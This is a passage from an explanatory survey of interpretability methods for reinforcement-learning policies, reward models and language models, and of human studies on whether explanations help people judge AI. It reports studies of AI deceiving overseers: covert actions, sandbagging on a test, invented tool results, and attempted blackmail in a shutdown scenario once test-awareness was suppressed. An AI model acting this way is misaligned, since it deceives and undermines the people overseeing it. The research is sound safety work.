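The researchers used 32 of these features to find comparisons that seemed likely to train a reward model badly. After they removed the worst 4% and retrained a small reward model, its safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed 4% at random. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the same information to damage a reward model.

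As with SARM's features, the labels can mislead. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature was more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. It may respond to answers that mention a harm while objecting to it. Someone who knew only the label and this difference would conclude that the model rewarded harmful content.

### What an audit can certify

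Correcting a known bias can also create a new problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's scores, and in some runs subtracted points for length. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty was responsible, because training without it changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

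A length penalty discourages the language model from hedging, and reward models tend to favour answers that sound confident. The language model could therefore make up for some of the lost reward by sounding surer of itself, an effect called reward bias substitution. A multiple-choice test showed no change in accuracy, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the penalty had worked.

Average results can also hide an overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method for removing length bias from five reward models. Over a whole set of responses, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones.

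Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't guarantee that a correction for a reward model's bias has worked, even if the testers know the true value of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test responses the same, and changes only the language model that training starts from. The correction removes the bias with one starting model, strengthens a different bias with another, and simply makes the agent worse with a third. The test results are identical each time because they don't depend on the starting model. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, but none of the 30 published methods in their survey came with enough evidence to rule them out.

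The researchers recommend training agents on the reward both before and after the correction, then examining what those agents write. Developers should use at least two different starting models and track response quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. In principle, this can distinguish a real correction from a substitution, but only if the developers can measure true quality and have listed every bias that matters. Both are difficult for tasks that need a learned reward.

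An audit can therefore prove that a reward model has a particular fault, as the hand-made pictures did for the missing goal, but passing one doesn't prove the model is sound. Michaud and colleagues warned in 2020 that their own methods could create a false sense of security. Engineers working on the jet could reduce that risk by examining the reward network again on flights by the agent trained with it. The mistaken reward for flying upside down, which affected only 1 in 10,000 recorded steps, might then be obvious from the first flight. They would have to repeat the check whenever they changed the reward or started training from a different policy.

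## Are explanations of opaque policies faithful?

Engineers who have audited a reward function still need to know why the agent trained on it acts as it does. If a neural network flies the jet, they have to rely on an explanation produced after training. Researchers have tested the main kinds of explanation. Most contain real information about the policy, but people tend to draw stronger conclusions from them than the explanations support.

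The most informative way to test an explanation is to change the agent's situation and observe how it responds. If an explanation attributes an aircraft's left bank to the target's position, moving the target should change the bank and moving a cloud should not. An explanation can look sensible and match all of the agent's past behaviour and still fail such a test.

### Saliency maps

Researchers can make saliency maps for a policy much as Michaud and colleagues did for reward models. They blur one part of an image at a time and measure how much the network's scores for its possible actions change. People then usually infer a strategy from the map. In the video game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top bricks. Maps of one agent highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggests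 that the agent had learned to aim there.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) looked at how often researchers check such inferences in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. Some of the claims would be very hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

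Atrey and colleagues propose splitting each claim into what the saliency map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it does as a result. For Breakout, the claim would be that the map highlights the bricks because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to send the ball there. This claim can be tested, because the highlighting should move sideways if the tunnel does.

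To test such predictions, they changed the game itself, because blurring part of a picture produces an image the game would never show, and a network's response to that image may reveal little about normal play. They trained agents to play Breakout and Amidar, in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies, using versions that let researchers reposition every object. They then tested three claims they had formed by watching the agents' maps, and the results supported none of them.

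In Breakout, shifting the bricks to the left made the highlighting on the tunnel fade, and shifting them to the right made it stronger. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The highlighting depended on where the tunnel was, so it was poor evidence that the agent aimed at tunnels in general.

In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Perhaps the agent used the score to work out where it was on its route. To test this, the researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's play by different amounts, yet the maps barely changed. The correlation between the change in the map and the change in reward was only 0.04 to 0.27.

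The last claim was that the Amidar agent watched for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to be highlighted more when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, however, distance had no consistent relationship with highlighting, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

The Amidar map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but it gave almost no information about how. The maps of the Pong networks that followed the opponent's paddle had the same weakness.

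Three claims about two agents are too few to estimate how many of the 46 published claims are false, but they are enough to support Atrey and colleagues' advice to form hypotheses from saliency maps and then test those hypotheses by experiment.

### Trees and rules fitted to a policy's decisions

A surrogate model covers the whole policy instead of a single picture, while the network stays in control. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, describe a current method:

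1. Run the policy for 1,000 episodes and record each state and the action the policy chose.
2. If the states are pictures, use a neural network to reduce each one to 16 numbers, called features.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to each decision.
4. Fit a decision tree or a simple formula that predicts the action from the features.

The third step uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The calculation reveals a state's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected action. It repeats this for every possible order:

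contribution of a feature = average over all orders of (expected action once the feature is known − expected action just before)

The expected action is an average over the states the policy visits that share the features revealed so far, so it can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. The jet that flew slowly whenever it flew low is an example. If the network makes it climb whenever it is slow, which is half the time, the chance of climbing is 0.5 before any feature is known. Revealing either that the jet is slow or that it is low raises this chance to 1, because the two always occur together. Whichever feature is revealed first gets the full 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 0.25, even though the network ignores altitude.

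The tree in the fourth step doesn't use these contributions, so it needs a separate check. Qian and colleagues measured how often the tree chose the same action as the network, then let it control the agent and compared its return with the network's. For one network trained to land a simulated spacecraft, the tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states, but its return was only 45.6% of the network's. A logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the features into a probability for each action, chose the same action as the network in 73.0% of states, and its return was 198.4% of the network's.

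Doubling the return is another sign that the formula failed as an explanation, because it clearly wasn't flying the way the network did, though the same result would be excellent in a replacement for the network. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) report equally odd results from an earlier version of the method. One surrogate agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and another agreed only 54.7% of the time but outscored its network at Road Runner.

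Other results for *ReShap* look better. Its trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the Ms. Pac-Man networks. A third network took the same action at every step, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the match was uninformative. Qian and colleagues measured agreement on the full trees, but they cut the printed trees to three levels so that people could read them. The Ms. Pac-Man features also have no names, so the first split in one tree tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

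*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) also trains its surrogate on situations the network wouldn't normally get into. Like VIPER, it runs the surrogate and records the network's actions, in this case wherever the two disagree. It also adds random noise to typical states and records the network's actions there. The resulting surrogate is a set of rules, each with a linear formula for the action in one region of states. Two rules performed as well as the network at driving a car out of a valley.

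Actions in these tasks are quantities, such as how hard to push, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measured the squared difference between the surrogate's action and the network's. Across nine control tasks, their rules generally matched the networks more closely than ordinary trees did. But a smaller error didn't always lead to a higher return, because small differences add up over an episode.

The rules also helped to improve some networks. If a rule pushes a cart right when its pole leans right, a mirrored rule should push left when the pole leans left. The researchers overrode the networks with mirrored rules and checked whether the return rose. With a two-part pole, this raised the return in 38% of attempts, by at most 5.0%. A higher return shows that the mirrored rule improved the network's behavior, but the original rule could still be a poor description of the network.

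### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

An agreement figure is an average over the states the network usually visits, and most of those may be easy. If the jet flies straight on 90% of steps, a one-leaf tree that always outputs "fly straight" agrees with the network 90% of the time but explains nothing. Reporting agreement separately for each action and for dangerous states would be more informative.

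Perfect agreement between a tree and a network still wouldn't show how the network reaches its decisions. Gross and colleagues trained 82 matching taxi networks. A tree fitted to one of them would fit the other 81 just as well, so it couldn't explain why some of them failed when they had extra jobs to do.

An experiment can often separate the possible explanations. For example, starting a simulated flight low and fast would show whether the jet's network responds to altitude or to airspeed. Atrey and colleagues applied the same kind of test to saliency maps. The jet experiment requires someone to notice that altitude and airspeed were always linked in the recordings.

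Counterfactual states come closer to having such a test built in. Atrey and colleagues mention a 2019 method by Olson and colleagues that generates an altered game screen on which the agent would choose a different action. Anyone can feed that screen to the network and confirm that the action changes. However, the new screen may differ from the old one in several ways, so the test doesn't show which difference mattered. The new screen may also show a situation that can't occur in the game.

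### Written reasoning

Many agents built on language models write out their reasoning in plain English before they act. This chain of thought can be read as an explanation of the decision. Unlike a decision tree fitted afterwards, it can also affect the decision, because the model's later words depend on its earlier ones. But it may omit what determined the decision, because the network also does calculations that it never writes down.

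Researchers can test for this by planting a hint. They ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint that points to a wrong answer and once without. If the model gives the wrong answer only when the hint is there, the hint caused the mistake. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

admission rate = answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

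If a hint changes 40 of a model's answers and its reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, the reasoning discloses the hint's influence 30% of the time. The other 28 explanations may be fluent and plausible, but they leave out the reason for the answer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, cite studies of this problem from 2023 and 2025 when they warn that a model's reasoning can't always show whether the model was flattering the user or was confused.

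Written reasoning can still affect what a model does. *AI safety tests have a new problem*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, describes a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research in which models sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. The models took more covert actions against their instructions when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added them. A surrogate's agreement figure can't provide this kind of evidence that the words influenced the models' actions.

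The same study also found reasoning that would have led a reader to predict the wrong action. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, but submitted only five answers, two of which it had changed to wrong ones.

Written reasoning is probably most reliable on tasks that a model can't do without it, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. Lindsey (2026), a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is why researchers at both companies care about what happens inside the network as well as what it writes.

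### Translating internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a language model's internal activity in English. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one layer and one word, and writes a short description. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. As with SARM's autoencoder, training minimises the squared error between the original and rebuilt numbers.

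The reconstructor can rebuild the activity only if the description contains a lot of information about it. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a low reconstruction error shows only that the text identifies the activity, which it can do while misdescribing it.

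For example, the verbaliser might write "the dashboard light is on" whenever a driving model is about to brake for a pedestrian. If the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence back into the right numbers, the error is zero even though the description is false. The two models train together, so nothing prevents them from developing a private code like this.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the verbaliser's descriptions may also draw on its own knowledge instead of the activity of the model it describes, because both start from the same base model. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions contain false claims about the text that model has just read, and that further training of the usual kind doesn't make these rarer.

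Bazzani and Mossing reduced such mistakes by adding a short final stage of training, in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method is also limited because the judge can check claims only against the text, which may not contain the information an auditor wants about a model's plans or suspicions.

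Even so, the descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. They also asked it to identify bloggers' ages and the periods of old books, and worded each request in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activity than when given the original text.

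In another test, Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool, and it sometimes invented a result without saying so. Some descriptions of its activity when it did this included phrases such as "mock license records". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recovered the secret word from most of the models trained to conceal one. Its method was better at detecting models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training than a method that saw only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods.

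Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him, gave an ethical reason and didn't mention that the situation might be a test. The descriptions of its activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model's own words almost never did.

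A verbaliser that has learned what such tests usually look like could have added that suspicion itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Those checks are better evidence for the result than the fluency of the descriptions.

The tool did less well at showing what would have changed the model's answer, which is the question that matters most for an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the correct option in the first 30 and beside a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, they took this to mean that the square had misled Qwen. Another language model then had to work out from the description alone whether Qwen had been misled.

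The tool's accuracy rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to it clearly helped. They suggest that the model's internal activity may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite a 2026 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read internal activity, including this one, gave no advantage over reading the transcript.

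Longer training made some descriptions less useful. When Qwen had to answer maths problems without writing any steps, early versions of the tool often named a method Qwen could plausibly have used. Later versions did so less often, although they reconstructed the activity more accurately. A developer who used reconstruction error to measure faithfulness would have chosen the less informative version.

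### Swapping one concept for another

Researchers can test a reading of internal activity more directly by changing the activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a model is ready to use at each point, whether or not it writes them. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" while Claude was working out a number of legs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency.

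The researchers did something similar with the blackmail scenario. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the scenario's emails, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they suppressed the patterns linked to those words, the model tried to blackmail the supervisor in some runs. This is strong evidence that the words corresponded to something the model used. It also shows a risk of relying on tests alone, because the model's good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation wasn't real.

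The lens gives a partial view, however. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that each pattern corresponds to one word, so the list can include "fake" without showing what the model treats as fake. When the researchers suppressed all these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, so much of its behaviour depends on activity that the lens doesn't show. The original lens also produced some spurious words, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) tried to filter out in *Circuits Updates*. If "fake" is missing from the list, that is only weak evidence that the model took the situation to be real.

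### How much faithfulness is enough

Rudin argues that an explanation simpler than the model can never be completely faithful, and these experiments don't contradict that. Two of the largest groups in the field no longer make complete explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to problems where it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within 18 months. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

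Some researchers think the retreat is premature. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence that networks tangle unrelated concepts together. He finds that at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer of some newer image networks are easy to interpret. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire, where Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons would be active (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). This is a fair test of a description, but a decision may involve many neurons, and an accurate description of each would not explain how they combine.

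Whether a partial explanation is good enough depends on how people use it. Suppose an agent hides something in 1 of every 10,000 runs, and a monitor flags 80% of those runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged runs are bad, but investigators can find most of the bad runs by reading about 1% of the total. They can then confirm each case by other means, as Anthropic did in its audit.

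The same monitor would be a poor basis for approving an agent. It would miss twenty bad runs in a million, which is far too many if each could crash an aircraft. Like audits of reward models, partial explanations are much more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

### A test with known reasons

Explanations of a real policy are hard to judge because nobody knows the true reason for its actions. Researchers could instead train networks whose reasons for acting they control. They might train 40 networks to fly the jet and to climb when it is both low and slow. A little extra training would make 20 of them respond only to altitude and the other 20 only to airspeed. On ordinary flights, where low altitude and low airspeed always occur together, all 40 would behave alike.

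Each explanation method would then be applied to one network at a time, with no label showing which kind it was. The method could examine the network's internals and run it on ordinary flights, but not on flights that were low and fast or high and slow. A separate program would read only the explanation and predict what the network does in those situations. Another program would attempt the same task using recordings of the ordinary flights, which contain no clue to the answer, so it should be right about half the time.

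A method whose explanations led to correct predictions for 38 of the 40 networks would have captured the real reason. A score of 22 would be no better than guessing, however sensible the explanations looked. A tree fitted to the ordinary flights would probably score about 20, even if it agreed with the network at every step.

For agents built on language models, researchers could plant reasons in the prompt, as they do with hints, and test whether an explanation improves predictions of what happens when the reason is removed. Karvonen and colleagues' result suggests that current tools would do badly. A good score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because planted reasons are probably simpler than most reasons an agent learns in training. Researchers would also need to include agents with no planted reason and count how often a method falsely reports one.

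## Do people judge better with readable models or explanations?

A readable tree or a faithful explanation is helpful only if people can use it, and researchers rarely test whether they can. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI but could identify only 128 that had tested a method on people. They searched titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some tests, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. Many of the tests they found measured little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable.

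Better experiments measure whether people can predict a model's behavior, catch its mistakes or make better decisions with it. These are different abilities. An engineer who has read a rule that makes a jet climb whenever its altitude is below 50 can predict that it will climb at 45, but may not notice that in a steep dive the climb would start too late. An engineer who does notice the problem may still replace the rule with a worse one.

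### Predicting what a model will do

Readable models help people most when the task is to predict what a policy will do. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to work out by hand how a policy would accelerate and change lanes in simulated traffic. Each person did this three times with a decision tree, a tree rewritten as a paragraph, and a neural network. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network, and both the tree and the paragraph were much quicker to use. They didn't improve with practice. The result is reassuring but unsurprising, since a policy people can work through by hand is simulatable almost by definition.

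People do not always prefer the format they understand best. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports that 231 people predicted an agent's actions better from a decision tree than from text, but rated one version of the text as more useful. Participants with little computing experience also made better predictions from that version than from the tree, so the best format depends on the reader.

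Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a similar task with their Ms. Pac-Man tree. Participants predicted the tree's moves, so a high score wouldn't show that they understood the network the tree was fitted to.

### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model with either two or eight features. Some could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their judgments came from how the researchers presented the model.

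The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. It therefore priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. The researchers wanted to know who would correct this.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's price. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same results.

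In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they knew there was a model. Seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment in the earlier experiments, so in the fourth they warned half the participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had.

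The participants were online workers using one kind of model, so a doctor reading a decision tree might do better. But the experiments are strong evidence that helping people predict a model's output doesn't necessarily help them catch its mistakes. The harm was easy to prevent, which suggests it came from the display and not from readability itself.

### Judging whether rules are safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a task closer to approving an agent before it is used. The participants judged rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold at particular times, such as reaching the flag within 20 steps and never entering certain squares.

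For each set of rules, participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- Some plan that obeys the rules loses.

Participants did practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases each and earned more money for correct answers. On average, they were right 45% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but approving everything would have scored about 50%, because half of the cases in the experiment were valid.

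Participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Approving unsafe rules is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one isn't enough, because the same rules can also allow a plan that loses.

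The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly with the format or complexity of the rules. However, even the longest rules had only 49 symbols, and rules for a real robot would usually be much longer.

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such languages, tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 who knew them best were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so an approver couldn't use their confidence to decide which judgments to trust.

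Siu and colleagues also examined 25 earlier papers that claimed such rules were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. The result also matters for readable reward functions. Karagulle and colleagues write theirs in a weighted version of the same language, and an expert who reviews the rules may approve a bad set.

Siu and colleagues recommend having people choose between several sets of rules instead of approving one, and showing examples of behaviour next to the rules. They also suggest training people to look for violations, as auditors do. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes software that spares people from reading formulas. It finds a run that one candidate formula allows and another forbids, then shows it to the user to accept or reject. For example, a user might accept a delivery robot that picks up an object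 and then delivers it, but reject one that does both at once. This seems promising, but the paper illustrates it with a simulated user, and real people could also make mistakes when they judge the runs.

### Explaining what an agent values

Experiments on reward functions have mostly tested whether people understand a reward, not whether they can tell that it is wrong. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many ways of explaining rewards. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, but rewards with more features took more mental effort and were harder to understand. Grouping related features into broader categories helped with complex rewards and reduced the mental effort.

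Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generated such groupings automatically. Their method looks for the grouping with the highest value of

information kept about the reward − β × information kept about the features

A larger β produces a coarser explanation. For the jet, a coarse one might distinguish only "too low", "target in view" and "target lost".

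They tested these explanations on people in two simulated tasks, moving around a grid and collecting coloured samples. More detailed explanations took more effort. Explanations that predicted the reward more accurately were associated with a better understanding of which features it valued in both tasks, but with a better understanding of how the agent should behave only in the grid task. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, likewise found that agreement about a reward's features is separate from agreement about behaviour. Someone could therefore read a reward function correctly and still not know what it will make an agent do.

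Automatic grouping also poses a safety risk. The formula measures information on average, so very rare situations hardly affect it. The grouping that scores best might therefore hide a mistaken reward for something the jet rarely does, such as flying upside down.

Seeing an agent's rewards can help people without technical training understand it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gave 124 people with no background in AI saliency maps, charts of an agent's rewards, both or neither. Those who got both described how the agent worked significantly better than those who got neither. Those who got only the reward charts had the most insight into its subtler behavior.

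Explanations may also help people correct a reward function. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave demonstrations to a robot that had learned a faulty reward function. Some received an explanation of which feature was at fault, while others watched the robot and often blamed the wrong feature. The explanations led to better corrections when the learning algorithm also assumed that people had focused on the named feature. However, the robot's software had already identified that feature, so people didn't have to find the fault themselves.

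### Making decisions with a model's advice

Most experiments with professionals are about doctors and opaque models. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues paid 257 medical students for correct diagnoses. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise average accuracy by about 3.4 points (0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6). But if the extra mistakes were ten times as harmful as the ones avoided, explanations would do slightly more harm than good.

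Results differ on whether explanations help people judge better. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. They found that misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

Medical experience seems to give people some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who diagnosed skin diseases with an AI's help. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a language model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but made them more likely to trust it when it was wrong.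 HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better and did best when they saw only the prediction. People also relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view.

Evidence that seems to support an AI's wrong answer can still mislead physicians. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least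 one did.

Chanda and colleagues didn't randomize how well supported the answers seemed. Some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the AI's answer plausible, so the difference may not be entirely due to the sources. A cited source also doesn't explain how the AI reached its answer.

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, but people can agree with a wrong model without having followed it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 120 cases in which pathologists saw a wrong prediction. Their final diagnosis matched the prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12, the pathologist had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

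Explanations don't always increase over-reliance, either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate harm, but it is a fair counterexample to the claim that explanations help and hurt equally.

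Cases in which explanations helped professionals recognise a bad model are harder to find. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. According to research cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check the advice than to accept it blindly. A pilot can compare "altitude below 50" with the altimeter in a second. A coloured patch on a scan shows a doctor where to look, but not whether the model interpreted that area correctly.

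An explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know if it is to help them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what readers could see for themselves.

These results partly support both sides of the medical dispute. Hatherley and colleagues expected understanding to make doctors more willing to use good advice, and explanations often have that effect. Babic and colleagues feared that explanations would make doctors overconfident, and that happens too. But most of these experiments compare an opaque model with and without explanations, so they can't show how well doctors would judge with a readable one. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human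 factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, came closer to testing this by giving ten sonographers a model that compares each scan with example images, much like Rudin's bird classifiers. Trust, reliance and performance varied between sonographers, and ten people are too few to establish the typical effect.

### Whether auditors would do better

People who want readable models could reply that an auditor, unlike a busy doctor or an online worker, has time and software, and studies the model itself instead of one patient or apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this kind of study when they read their formula, saw that it overvalued bathrooms, and used this to design the apartments that fooled the participants. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Delfosse and colleagues also read a tree and found that the Pong agent relied on its opponent.

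These successes show that a readable model can help a skilled person find a fault, but not how often it does, because the researchers had built the models themselves and nobody counted the faults they missed. An outside auditor wouldn't know the model as well, and might be working on a task where the right behaviour is less obvious than in Pong.

Expertise and general training don't seem to be enough to prevent mistakes. Even the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment who knew formal methods made many. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct suggestions. But a general course on AI differs from practice in finding faults, and these physicians were treating fictional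 patients rather than auditing a model.

A stronger reason to expect auditors to do better is that they can use software. The rules of capture the flag define exactly what counts as losing, so a program could search for a losing plan, much as Z3 found the position from which Bastani's Pong controller could lose. An auditor with such a program wouldn't have to be good at logic. The 45% score is therefore a good reason not to approve formal rules just by reading them, but a much weaker reason not to use rules that software can check.

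However, software can't check a learned reward function in the same way, because there is no written definition of good behaviour to check it against. A program could find the flights that a reward tree scores highest, but a person would have to judge whether the flights deserve those scores. People's judgment matters most here, but hardly any studies have tested it.

### Testing engineers on reward functions

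A good experiment would test the same people on prediction, fault-finding and decisions. Researchers could give 120 flight-test engineers 12 reward functions each for the jet, six of them sound and six with planted faults, such as a high reward for flying upside down. Forty engineers would get reward trees, forty neural networks with the best available explanations, and forty neural networks without explanations. Half of each group would have ten minutes per reward function, and the other half would have two hours, a simulator and software that searches for flights with unexpectedly high rewards.

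The engineers would first predict which of two flights gets the higher reward. They would then say whether the reward function had a fault and, if so, name it. Finally, they would approve, correct or reject the function. The researchers would train agents on the approved and corrected versions and count how often those agents flew dangerously.

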